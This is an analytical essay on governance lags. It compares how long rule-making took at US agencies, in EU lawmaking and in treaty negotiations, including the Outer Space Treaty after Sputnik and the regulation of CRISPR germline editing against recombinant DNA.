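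That estimate is probably too high. Pierce bases it on a rule that takes two years after the proposal, but the department finished about 90% of its rules within that time even in the slower period. For a rule that took one year after the proposal, the same ratio gives a total under four years. A rule on fishing in a wildlife refuge also needs less preparation than a limit on toxic air pollution. But Pierce is right that the Interior figures leave out an important part of the response lag.

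Pierce also argues that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year that are costly and controversial. Later figures partly support him. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* covers 361 rules from 2005 to 2014 that each had an economic effect of at least $100 million. It measures the time from a rule's first entry in the government's published agenda, which can come well before the proposal. The median was 401 days, or 440 days without the 22 rules that had no prior proposal or agenda entry. However, 40 of the rules (11%) took more than five years, compared with less than 1% at the Department of the Interior. Long delays are therefore more common for important rules, but the typical one took little more than a year. The true median may be longer, since agencies sometimes begin work before a rule enters the agenda. The article also has a political purpose, which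 is to show that agencies face too few obstacles.

Pierce would use the nineteenth century, when courts rarely reviewed what agencies did, as the period before ossification. In a summary of his reply, Pierce (2014) notes that the inspectors appointed under the Steamboat Act of 1852 needed only five years to take the steps that reduced explosions. The federal agency for car safety, by contrast, took 20 years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. One case from each century can't establish a trend. The five years also exclude the 36 years between the first deadly American steamboat explosion and the law that gave the inspectors their powers.

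### Workplace safety standards

OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, is an extreme case. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. According to *GAO Chief*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, OSHA takes 50% longer than the EPA to set a standard.

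| Standards finished in | Number | Average time from start to final rule | Part of it after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 months | 30 months |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 months | 50 months |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 months | 36 months |

GAO saw no clear trend in these figures. Grouping standards by the year they were finished makes rule-making in the 1980s look faster than it was, because OSHA opened only in 1971 and a standard finished in 1983 could not have taken more than about 12 years. Grouping GAO's 58 standards by the year work began makes rule-making appear to speed up instead, with an average of 12.8 years for standards begun in the 1970s, 6.6 for the 1980s and 6.4 for later ones.

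That apparent improvement is also an artefact. GAO's list starts in 1981, so it omits standards that OSHA began and finished in the 1970s. It ends in 2010, so it also omits standards that were still unfinished then. OSHA had been working on silica dust since 1997, on beryllium since 2000 and on walking surfaces since 2003, and it completed these standards only in 2016 and 2017. Adding them raises the average for the latest group to about 8.4 years.

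Fixed notice periods account for little of this time, since even a 90-day comment period is only about 3% of 93 months. The experts and officials GAO interviewed blamed the growing number of required analyses, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts. For example, OSHA must show that each industry affected by a standard can afford it and has the technology to comply. For evidence, its staff generally depend on employers who volunteer to let them in. OSHA also delayed some standards while it concentrated on another one.

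### European laws

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council of national ministers must agree on the text. They usually do so in informal negotiations, called trilogues, in time for the first formal round of votes, called the first reading. *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) gives the share of laws adopted at first reading, and European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) gives the average durations.

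| Parliamentary term | Adopted at first reading | Average time, first reading | Average time, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–19 | 89% | 18 months | 39 months |
| 2019–24 | 86% | 17 months | 39 months |

Weighting the two durations by these shares gives an average of about 20 months in both terms. This is the best evidence here for a constant duration, although it covers only ten years, during which the formal procedure stayed the same. The average excludes the Commission's work before the proposal and any transition period before the law applies. Individual laws also vary widely, and the AI Act took more than three years.

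First-reading agreements in the EU took an average of 17 months over the full 2019–24 term. Four and a half years into the term, the average was 15 months, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). That was three months less than in the previous term, which suggested that the EU was speeding up. The average presumably rose afterward because the slowest negotiations finished last.

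### Treaties

The six treaties below show how much negotiation and ratification times can vary. They are not a representative sample, so their average would mean little.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Length of talks | Wait for entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | almost 5 years | 2 months |
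| Law of the sea | December 1973 | December 1982 | November 1994 | 9 years | 12 years |
| Chemical weapons ban | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | about 13 years | 4 years |
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 2 months | 1 month |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | not in force | under 3 years | over 30 years so far |

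The two test-ban treaties address the same technology, but one took effect after two months and the other still has not after 30 years. The partial ban needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had negotiated it. The comprehensive ban cannot take effect until all 44 listed countries ratify it, and several have refused. The convention on nuclear accidents, which governments drafted after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, needed the consent of only three countries. Negotiators choose these thresholds, so the wait for ratification depends partly on how they write the treaty.

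Chernobyl suggests that a disaster can shorten the talks themselves, but the convention that followed required governments only to share information, whereas the chemical weapons ban required them to destroy weapons and admit inspectors. Governments can also agree quickly without a disaster, as they did in the 1966 negotiations on outer space.

### What speeds up rule-making

Congress or the courts set time limits for nine of the 58 workplace standards. OSHA finished these nine in an average of 55 months, compared with about 100 months for the other 49. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some procedural steps and may have set deadlines mainly for rules it already considered urgent. But Yackee and Yackee also found, in a study of all federal agencies, that rules with deadlines were finished sooner, after allowing for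 differences such as agency budget.

A statutory deadline can speed up an agency's work even if the agency misses it. Pierce objects that agencies rarely meet these deadlines, but an agency that finishes in three years instead of six has saved three years, even if the law gave it only two.

Elections can delay a rule if officials wait for the result, but they can also speed up rule-making. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) compared periods when one party controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency with periods of divided government, using laws passed from 1995 to 2014 and agency rules from 1997 to 2014. Under unified government, Congress was more likely to set deadlines and agencies finished rules faster, especially when they had a deadline. The paper explains this as a race to complete policies before the next election gives opponents a say.

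Unified government isn't essential, though. According to the Cato Institute, agencies issued 61 major final rules under the Dodd-Frank financial reform and the Affordable Care Act between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012. Republicans, who opposed both laws, controlled the House for nearly all of that time. The two laws were among President Obama's main achievements, and his administration wanted the rules in place before the 2012 election.

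In an emergency, an agency can sometimes skip the comment period. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* quotes the legal test, which allows this for "good cause" if the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. OSHA has a separate power to issue emergency temporary standards, but as of a 2012 GAO report, it had not used this power since 1983 because it found the required evidence hard to compile.

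OSHA moved much faster during the Covid-19 pandemic. In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to ensure their workers were vaccinated or tested weekly. OSHA published the emergency standard 57 days later, on 5 November, whereas its standards take almost eight years on average. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the standard because it found that OSHA had probably exceeded its powers. OSHA's fastest ordinary standard, a 15-month update of the exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals, also failed in court. Two cases don't prove that fast rules are generally vulnerable in court, but responding quickly achieves little if a court soon removes the rule.

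Lawmaking can change speed without a change in procedure. The European Parliament reported 176 laws adopted between the 2019 elections and the end of 2021, 24 more than in the same part of the previous term. For much of that time, negotiators could not meet in person, which changed the trust between them. The count suggests that losing face-to-face meetings did not stop European lawmaking, though it doesn't measure how long each law took.

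### Average and spread

The average time that rule-making takes is sometimes stable, as it was for European lawmaking from 2014 to 2024, but it can change. At the Department of the Interior, it rose when courts, presidents and Congress demanded more of agencies. This is evidence against a fixed duration, but it does not support a proportional lag, because the increase had no evident connection with how fast technologies matured. None of these studies recorded maturation times, so they cannot be used to estimate the elasticity b.

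Whether OSHA's response time can be called "fixed" also depends on how much it varies, and it varies widely. Half of its standards took between about 4 and 11 years. The hazard alone doesn't explain the differences, since three successive standards on asbestos took 2.6, 5.9 and 6.5 years. An estimate of eight years would be badly wrong for most individual standards.

The variation in how long standards take matters when a technology speeds up. Suppose OSHA starts work on a hazard as soon as someone demonstrates it, and takes as long as it did for one of the standards on GAO's list. If the hazard takes 10 years to mature, the rule would arrive in time with 42 of the 58 durations, or 72%. If the hazard matures five times faster, in 2 years, the rule would arrive in time with only 5 of them, or 9%. If every standard took the average time, these shares would be 100% and 0%.

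Rule-making times can vary this much without depending on the speed of technology, in which case b is 0 for the response lag. But the variation suggests that less of the time is rigid than the fixed-lag view implies. The earlier example of a minimum lag assumed that three of 15 years could not be shortened. For an agency that already has the necessary powers, the true minimum seems to be months. If the agency first needs a new statute, the wait for it adds to the total, and the American figures here do not include that wait.

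## Spaceflight from Sputnik to the Outer Space Treaty and after

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to station nuclear weapons in space, took effect on 10 October 1967, so the governance lag was ten years and six days. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect almost 25 years after the first nuclear explosion. As far as anyone knows, no state had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit before the ban took effect, and none has since.

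| Date | Technical step | Legal or diplomatic step |
|---|---|---|
| August 1957 | | Western governments propose an inspection system for space, which the Soviet Union rejects |
| October 1957 | Sputnik | |
| August–September 1958 | The United States explodes three nuclear weapons in space | |
| 1959 | A Soviet probe hits the Moon | A temporary UN space committee reports |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbits the Earth | The permanent UN space committee first meets, and a UN resolution rejects national claims in space |
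| July 1962 | Starfish Prime, the largest nuclear explosion in space | |
| August–October 1963 | | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign a test ban that covers space, and it takes effect |
| October and December 1963 | | Two UN resolutions, one against weapons of mass destruction in space and one on general principles |
| February 1966 | Luna 9, a Soviet probe, makes the first soft landing on the Moon | |
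| June 1966 | | The United States and the Soviet Union submit draft treaties |
| January 1967 | The Soviet Union tests a rocket for attacking from orbit | States sign the Outer Space Treaty two days later |
| October 1967 | | The treaty takes effect |
| July 1969 | People land on the Moon | |

### What the treaty forbids

The U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* gives the full text of the Outer Space Treaty. Under Article IV, states promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, install them on the Moon, or otherwise station them in space. They may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, without military bases, weapons tests or military manoeuvres. Under other articles, states may not claim territory in space, are responsible for what their companies do there, and must pay for damage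 caused by objects they launch. A state can withdraw after giving a year's notice.

The ban allows conventional weapons in orbit, as well as nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. The treaty forbids weapons tests only on celestial bodies, though President Johnson claimed that it prohibited testing weapons in space. It also does not let one state inspect another's satellites in orbit. *The Province of All Mankind*, Buono's (2025) history of American space diplomacy, recounts that the senior official Cyrus Vance admitted this weakness to senators. He said that the Soviet Union could secretly orbit a few nuclear weapons, but that so few would not be a significant threat.

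Two days before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union tested a rocket that could carry a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, avoiding the early-warning radars, which faced north. Some American officials thought this weapon broke the treaty. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara argued that it did not, because it never completed an orbit. On his reading, the treaty did not cover the closest thing to an orbital nuclear weapon that anyone had built. The Soviet Union abandoned the weapon within 20 years and never used it to put a warhead in orbit.

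The treaty also deals with more than one hazard, and the lag depends on which one we measure.

| Hazard | Starting date | First binding rule | Governance lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Sputnik, October 1957 | Outer Space Treaty, October 1967 | 10 years |
| Nuclear explosions in space | First American test, August 1958 | Test ban, October 1963 | 5 years 1 month |
| Claims to lunar territory | First probe to hit the Moon, September 1959 | Outer Space Treaty, October 1967 | 8 years 1 month |
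| Claims to lunar territory | First people on the Moon, July 1969 | Outer Space Treaty, October 1967 | −1 year 9 months |

For nuclear explosions, the rule came too late to prevent damage. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. In Hawaii, some 900 miles away, street lamps went out and burglar alarms rang. The explosion also added a radiation belt around the Earth that damaged at least six satellites, including Britain's first. The Georgetown Security Studies Review reports damage to a third of all satellites in low orbit within seven months. If we date the hazard's maturity to this explosion, the exposure gap was 15 months.

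We can't calculate an exposure gap for weapons in orbit because nobody has stationed any there, so the hazard has no maturation date. The treaty may be part of the reason nobody has. A study comparing governance lags with maturation times would have to leave out this case, along with any case in which a rule stopped a technology from maturing.

### Ten years or seventeen months

President Johnson called for a treaty on 7 May 1966, saying "We should not lose time" in his *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts on 16 June, a UN subcommittee of 28 states began work on 12 July, and the negotiators announced an agreed text on 8 December. The treaty took effect 17 months after Johnson's statement and 120 months after Sputnik's launch, so 103 months had passed before he called for it.

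Johnson later boasted that the negotiations had taken less than six months. They went quickly because the negotiators already had most of the text. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, recalled that the two sides agreed on 80% of it at the start. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967), by the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons, traces much of the wording to the UN declaration of December 1963 and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. The subcommittee spent only a few minutes on the article that bans territorial claims.

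The remaining disputes were about access. The United States wanted the right to visit any base on the Moon at any time, whereas the Soviet Union would accept only reciprocal visits. The Soviet Union also demanded that any country allowing one power to track satellites from its territory allow the other to do the same. It dropped this demand in the autumn, and the United States accepted reciprocal visits.

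Work on the Outer Space Treaty took longer than the six months of bargaining, because governments had been drafting parts of the text since 1959. But it did not fill the ten years between Sputnik and the treaty, since for much of that time the United States and the Soviet Union were not trying to agree on a separate treaty for space.

### What filled the other years

Until 1963, Western governments would not agree to limit weapons in space without inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected because it feared inspectors would discover how far behind its arsenal was. The Soviet Union insisted that the United States first give up its missile bases abroad, which the West would not accept.

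In the spring of 1962 Canada proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. An American committee advised President Kennedy to oppose the proposal because it did not provide for inspections. Kennedy asked whether each side could simply declare that it would keep such weapons out of space and monitor the other with its own equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles, that a ban without inspections would set a bad precedent, and that the Soviet Union could develop such weapons in secret. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October. When American officials approached the Soviet Union on 17 October, at the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet diplomats again asked for foreign bases to be removed.

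A year later both conditions were gone. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the American official Raymond Garthoff told a Soviet counterpart that the United States would not insist on inspections, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko soon publicly offered a ban. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution against such weapons 28 days after Gromyko's speech. Buono gives several reasons for the change: the missile crisis had frightened both governments, the United States wanted other countries to accept its spy satellites, and the Soviet Union had stopped objecting to them because its own had become useful.

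Most of this delay was political, but technology affected the politics. If the Soviet Union had developed good spy satellites sooner, it might have dropped its objections sooner. The missile crisis, by contrast, had little to do with spaceflight.

The resolution of October 1963 was soft law, so the governance lag continued for another four years. The UN's space lawyers spent much of 1964 and 1965 on separate agreements about rescuing astronauts and paying for damage. Some American officials also thought it was too early for detailed law, an early version of the argument for waiting on purpose. Before Sputnik, the US Navy's chief lawyer had compared space law to a highway code written by people who did not know how cars perform. After Sputnik, a State Department lawyer pointed out that no government had objected to satellites passing overhead, so a right of passage was emerging without a treaty.

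In December 1965 Goldberg told the General Assembly that a treaty on the Moon would be necessary within a few years. Luna 9 landed less than two months later, and Johnson called for the treaty three months after that. In the letter accompanying the American draft, which the UN published as *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), Goldberg wrote that the speed of progress in space allowed "no delay". Dembling and Arons report that the other delegations also wanted rules in place before anyone landed on the Moon. This is the best evidence for a proportional lag, because a technical advance moved governments to act within months.

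A writer in The Space Review offers a different explanation, that Johnson wanted to cut spending on space to pay for the war in Vietnam. Officials did have doubts about the cost. The U.S. State Department quotes one of its own policy papers from the period, in which officials saw "no compelling reasons" to pursue further space goals at the pace of the Moon race. But the treaty does not limit spending, and Johnson's budget does not explain why the Soviet Union signed. The writer also wrongly claims that the UN saw the treaty only in its final form. Dembling and Arons describe how the 28 delegations debated it article by article in the summer of 1966.

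We can roughly estimate b by imagining that spaceflight had developed twice as fast. Luna 9 would have landed around December 1961, when both sides still insisted on their conditions. If those conditions had still disappeared only in September 1963, and a treaty had again taken 17 months, it would have taken effect in early 1965, about 7.4 years after Sputnik instead of 10. That gives a b of about 0.4, somewhat closer to a fixed lag than to a proportional one. This assumes that faster spaceflight would not have changed the date of the political thaw. If it had brought the thaw forward, b would be higher.

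### A ban on something few people wanted

Many historians think the treaty was easy to agree on because neither side gave up much. One of them, Walter McDougall, considered it "all show and no substance" as a way to keep space free of weapons. Orbital weapons were less accurate and more expensive than ground-based missiles. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, said publicly that putting weapons in orbit was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future.

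Both powers were interested in orbital weapons, so the sceptics go too far if they mean that nobody was. The Soviet Union started three programmes for orbital attack, and the US Air Force studied several. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, thought bombs in orbit might even make deterrence more stable by making a surprise attack harder. A fairer reading is that both powers gave up little at the time by accepting the ban, and avoided an expensive competition that neither was sure to win.

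Compliance was also unusually easy to check. Only two governments had rockets powerful enough to orbit heavy nuclear weapons, and the United States thought its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. A ban on something a small group could build in a laboratory would be harder to check.

### Four more agreements

The UN produced four more space agreements in the next 12 years. *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022) lists them: the rescue of astronauts (1968), liability for damage (1972), the registration of spacecraft (1975) and activities on the Moon (1979). The UN has not adopted a new space treaty since.

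The Moon Agreement took the longest and achieved the least. The Soviet Union introduced a draft in 1971, and the UN space committee accepted a compromise only in July 1979, according to the lawyer Art Dula, who campaigned against it. The agreement needed five ratifications and took effect in 1984, according to ESA's *Moon Agreement*. The Outer Space Treaty had also needed five, including those of the three main powers, and got them in less than nine months. Fewer than 20 countries have joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China have not ratified it. NASA's summary of Buono's *Governing the Moon* describes it as never ratified, which is true of those three but not of the countries that joined.

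The main dispute was about money. The agreement calls the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and says countries should share them fairly under a future international system. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* pointed out that this does not forbid mining, but the agreement's opponents expected the system to make mining unprofitable. L5 News (1982), the newsletter of a group that advocated space settlement, reported that President Reagan did not plan to send the agreement to the Senate.

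The slow progress on the Moon Agreement doesn't count against the idea that governance lags follow the pace of technology, because lunar exploration had slowed too. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and no spacecraft made a soft landing there between 1976 and 2013. Negotiators had no deadline without another milestone like Luna 9, the first soft landing on the Moon. The years since about 2015 are a better test, because spaceflight has sped up again.

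### More satellites, but no new treaty

Rockets reached orbit nearly 130 times in 1967, a record that stood until 2021. The annual number fell to little more than 50 in the mid-2000s, then rose to more than 250 in 2024. The number of working satellites grew faster because a single rocket can now carry dozens. It rose from about 1,000 in the early 2010s to more than 12,000 by late 2025, when SpaceX owned well over half of them.

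More satellites make collisions more likely, and each collision scatters debris that can cause others. Debris has been a hazard since at least June 1961, when an American rocket stage exploded in orbit and left about 300 trackable pieces. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. According to the Stimson Center, this produced more than 2,000 pieces large enough to track and raised the risk of collision for about 700 satellites.

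In June 2007 the UN space committee adopted voluntary guidelines on debris, under which states should prevent explosions in orbit, avoid destroying satellites on purpose, and remove old ones from crowded orbits. The Chinese test probably did not prompt the guidelines, since space agencies had agreed on similar ones in 2002 and the UN text was nearly finished when the test took place. There is still no binding international rule aimed at debris, so the lag, counted from the explosion of 1961, is at least 65 years. The Outer Space Treaty and the 1972 agreement on liability make states pay for some of the harm debris causes, but they do not limit how much debris a state may create.

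National governments have moved further. In 2004 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites because they use radio, began requiring applicants to explain how they would limit debris. The American lag is therefore 43 years, if a duty to submit a plan counts as a rule aimed at the hazard. In 2022 the FCC adopted a stricter rule requiring operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their mission. The European Commission proposed binding debris rules for the EU in 2025.

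National law can also be quick. A private American company launched a rocket into space for the first time in September 1982, and Congress passed a law on licences for private launches in October 1984. The law was partly meant to help the industry, which had needed approval from several agencies. In 2015, before anyone had mined anything in space, Congress gave American companies the right to own what they mine there. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. These laws came early, but they mainly protect investors rather than guard against a hazard.

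The original ban has also come under pressure. In early 2024 American officials warned that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. The United States and Japan then sponsored a UN Security Council resolution, described in The Space Review's *Nukes in space*, that reaffirmed the ban. It also called on states not to develop such weapons, something the treaty does not forbid. The Space Review reports that Russia vetoed the resolution on 24 April, although President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. The veto left Russia's duties under the treaty unchanged, but it prevented the Council from closing this gap in the ban when far more satellites were at risk than in 1962.

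### Pace, numbers and interests

The table compares the pace of launches with the rules governments agreed on. Launches are only a rough measure of how fast the technology advanced, and the figures are rounded.

| Period | Successful launches a year | Who launched | New international treaties on space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–62 | 2, rising to about 70 | Two governments | None |
| 1963–67 | 55, rising to nearly 130 | Mainly the same two | Test ban, Outer Space Treaty |
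| 1968–79 | 105 to 130 | The same two, and a few newcomers | Rescue, liability, registration, Moon |
| 1980–2015 | 50 to 130 | About ten states, and the first companies | None |
| 2016–24 | 80, rising to over 250 | About ten states, and many companies | None |

Launches roughly doubled between 1963 and 1967 and tripled between 2016 and 2024. Governments agreed on two treaties in the earlier period and none in the later one, so rapid technical change alone does not produce rules. But the later period also differed in other ways. The UN space committee has grown from 28 members to more than 100, and because it decides by consensus, any member can block an agreement. Satellites have also become far more valuable to armies and companies, so more people stand to lose from new limits.

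The role of companies matters when the 1967 treaty is used as a model for AI, as Verity Harding does in *AI Needs You*. She calls AI a "blank sheet for global norms", like space in the 1950s. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) thinks this is an exaggeration. He notes that by 2022 companies released nearly all the significant AI models that Stanford University tracked. In 1966, by contrast, the two governments that negotiated the treaty owned nearly all the rockets.

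The table covers few periods, and the pace of technology, the number of powers and their interests all changed at once, so we can't tell from it how much each one mattered. The agreements on rescue and liability allow a cleaner comparison. The same UN lawyers discussed both from 1962, while the same two powers dominated spaceflight. The rescue agreement took effect in December 1968 and the liability agreement in September 1972, almost four years later. Neither the pace of technology nor the number of powers explains the difference, because both were the same for the two agreements. A more likely reason is that returning a stranded astronaut costs a government little, while paying for any damage its rockets cause could be very expensive.

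## CRISPR germline editing compared with recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA, from the early 1970s, and CRISPR, from 2012, are both ways of altering genes, and both times some leading scientists in the field asked their colleagues to hold back. Comparing them may therefore help estimate how strongly governance lags respond to the pace of technology. The first binding American rule took effect after about 44 months for recombinant DNA and 42 months for CRISPR. If CRISPR matured several times faster, these lags would suggest that governments need about three and a half years regardless of technical speed. But other rules give very different lags for CRISPR, and the editing of human embryos may not have matured faster at all.

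### How the two techniques work

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. They cut DNA at particular sequences with some enzymes and join the pieces with others. They can then add a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide, so one altered bacterium soon produces billions that carry the gene. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined the DNA of a monkey virus to genes from the bacterium *E. coli*. The next year Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put an engineered plasmid into *E. coli*, which copied it and became resistant to an antibiotic.

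The monkey virus carried genes that can cause tumours, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biologist Robert Pollack worried that such genes might get into the bacteria and endanger laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he put off further experiments. Others feared that harmless bacteria might start to produce toxins.

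CRISPR changes the DNA already inside a cell. A short piece of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. The cell then repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair, for example by supplying a corrected sequence for the cell to copy. To target a different gene, they need only a new piece of guide RNA. Most medical uses edit cells in a patient's blood or organs, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Germline editing alters an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so later generations can inherit the change.

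Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes several ways CRISPR germline editing can go wrong. The enzyme may cut in the wrong place, or the cell may repair the cut incorrectly and even lose a whole chromosome. The edit often succeeds in only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result doesn't prove that the rest of the embryo is healthy.

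The hazards therefore differ more than the techniques do. An accident with recombinant DNA could have happened in any laboratory that used it, but creating a gene-edited child requires a deliberate act, a fertility clinic and a woman willing to carry the embryo.

### The stages side by side

The table counts months from the first publication of each technique, in October 1972 and June 2012.

| Stage | Recombinant DNA | Month | CRISPR in human embryos | Month |
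|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Berg's group joins DNA from different organisms | 0 | Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues cut chosen DNA sequences in a test tube | 0 |
| First use in the organism that caused concern | Cohen and Boyer's bacteria, mid-1973 | about 9 | Chinese scientists edit human embryos, April 2015 | 34 |
| Scientists call for restraint | Letter from Berg and colleagues, July 1974 | 21 | Articles in *Nature* and *Science*, March 2015 | 33 |
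| US government acknowledges the hazard | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets up a committee, October 1974 | 24 | Bill in the House of Representatives, June 2015 | 36 |
| International conference | Asilomar, California, February 1975 | 28 | Washington, December 2015 | 41 |
| First binding US rule | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 44 | Condition in a spending law, December 2015 | 42 |
| First known case of the feared outcome | None | – | He Jiankui announces the birth of edited twins, November 2018 | 77 |
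| China's criminal provision | – | – | In force March 2021 | 104 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) framework | – | – | July 2021 | 108 |

Although called guidelines, the NIH document counts as a binding rule because scientists had to follow it to keep their NIH grants. The agency released it on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine dates it to July, when the agency printed it in the Federal Register.

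The two American lags are almost equally long, but they divide differently between recognition and response. Recognition took 24 months and response 20 for recombinant DNA, compared with 36 and 6 for CRISPR. Dating recognition of CRISPR to April 2015, when the NIH's director said the agency would not fund embryo editing, would shift two months between its recognition and response lags.

The NIH took longer to respond partly because it wrote much more. Its guidelines sorted experiments by danger and set precautions for each kind, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The condition of December 2015 is about 100 words long, and Congress attached it as a rider to the yearly law that funds the FDA. Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo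 Editing*, reported that the House bill containing it was introduced on 17 June. By December the rider was part of a $1.1 trillion spending bill, and Business Insider's *Congress just put a massive roadblock in the way* pointed out that President Obama had to sign the bill or risk a government shutdown. He signed it on 18 December, so the rider became law on the federal budget's timetable.

Recognition came later for CRISPR because the worrying use came later. For recombinant DNA, Pollack raised his concern before Berg's group had published. The 2012 CRISPR paper described experiments in a test tube, and concern about human embryos grew sharply only in early 2015, amid rumours, which proved true, that scientists in China had edited some. Those embryos could not have developed into babies. Measured from when each technique first worked in the organism that caused concern, the lag was about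 36 months for recombinant DNA and 8 for CRISPR.

### Which rule ends the lag

Other rules could also be counted, and the rider works in an unusual way. FDA Law Blog's *Senate and House Lawmakers Add to FDA’s To-Do List* gives the wording of the 2015 bills, which barred the agency from spending money to review or approve trials involving embryos with heritable changes. That wording alone might have let such trials go ahead, because American law normally allows a drug trial to begin 30 days after the application unless the FDA objects. The current wording prevents this by treating any such application as never received. Since nobody may lawfully start a trial without applying, the rider works as a ban, although it binds only the FDA and contains no penalty for doctors.

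| Rule | In force | Who must obey | Lag from the 2012 paper | Lag from the first edited human embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | December 1999 | The countries that ratified it | −151 months | −184 months |
| US rider | December 2015 | The FDA | 42 months | 8 months |
| China's criminal provision | March 2021 | Everyone in China | 104 months | 70 months |
| Worldwide binding ban | Not yet | – | at least 171 months | at least 137 months |

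The Oviedo Convention is a treaty on medicine and human rights that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. In December 1999, more than 12 years before the CRISPR paper, the treaty took effect for the first countries that ratified it. About 30 countries have joined. Britain and Germany have not, but both passed national laws against germline modification in 1990. The governance lag for CRISPR was therefore negative in much of Europe, because the rules came before the technology.

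China's lag is harder to establish. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, under an existing law, and sentenced him to three years in prison. A new provision making it a crime to implant an edited embryo took effect 14 months after the verdict and 27 months after the announcement. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, wrongly puts this change of law before the conviction.

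Health ministry rules from 2003 already barred Chinese fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of embryos for reproduction. If those rules count, China's lag was about minus nine years, because they predate CRISPR. But they carried only light penalties and did not stop He. A negative lag therefore does not guarantee protection, and the 104-month figure may better describe how long China took to add a serious penalty than how long it took to make a rule.

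The WHO framework of July 2021 advises governments on how to oversee genome editing and recommends a way to report suspected illegal work, but it is soft law and does not end any lag. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, counts 70 countries whose laws rule out germline editing. Only a worldwide treaty, or similar laws everywhere, could close the gaps these laws leave between countries.

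The length of the lag for recombinant DNA also depends on which rule is counted. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone working with recombinant DNA in the city. The National Library of Medicine overlooks this when it writes that none of the proposed federal, state or local laws passed in the 1970s. The lag was about 52 months for a private company in Cambridge, while companies in most other places had no comparable rule for years.

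### Whether CRISPR matured faster

The best data on how quickly biotechnologies spread come from work that the US Department of Homeland Security funded at Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. In *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology*, Jackson, Sumner and colleagues traced 22 laboratory techniques invented between 1937 and 2012. For each technique, they looked for the year it reached milestones such as the first commercial kit or the first university laboratory class. They also judged when people with little training or money could have used it. The techniques include molecular cloning, their name for Cohen and Boyer's method, and PCR, a way of copying DNA that dates from 1985.

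| Years from invention until | Molecular cloning (1973) | PCR (1985) | CRISPR (2012) | Median of the techniques with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kits or reagents were on sale | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Someone with a bachelor's degree could use it | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
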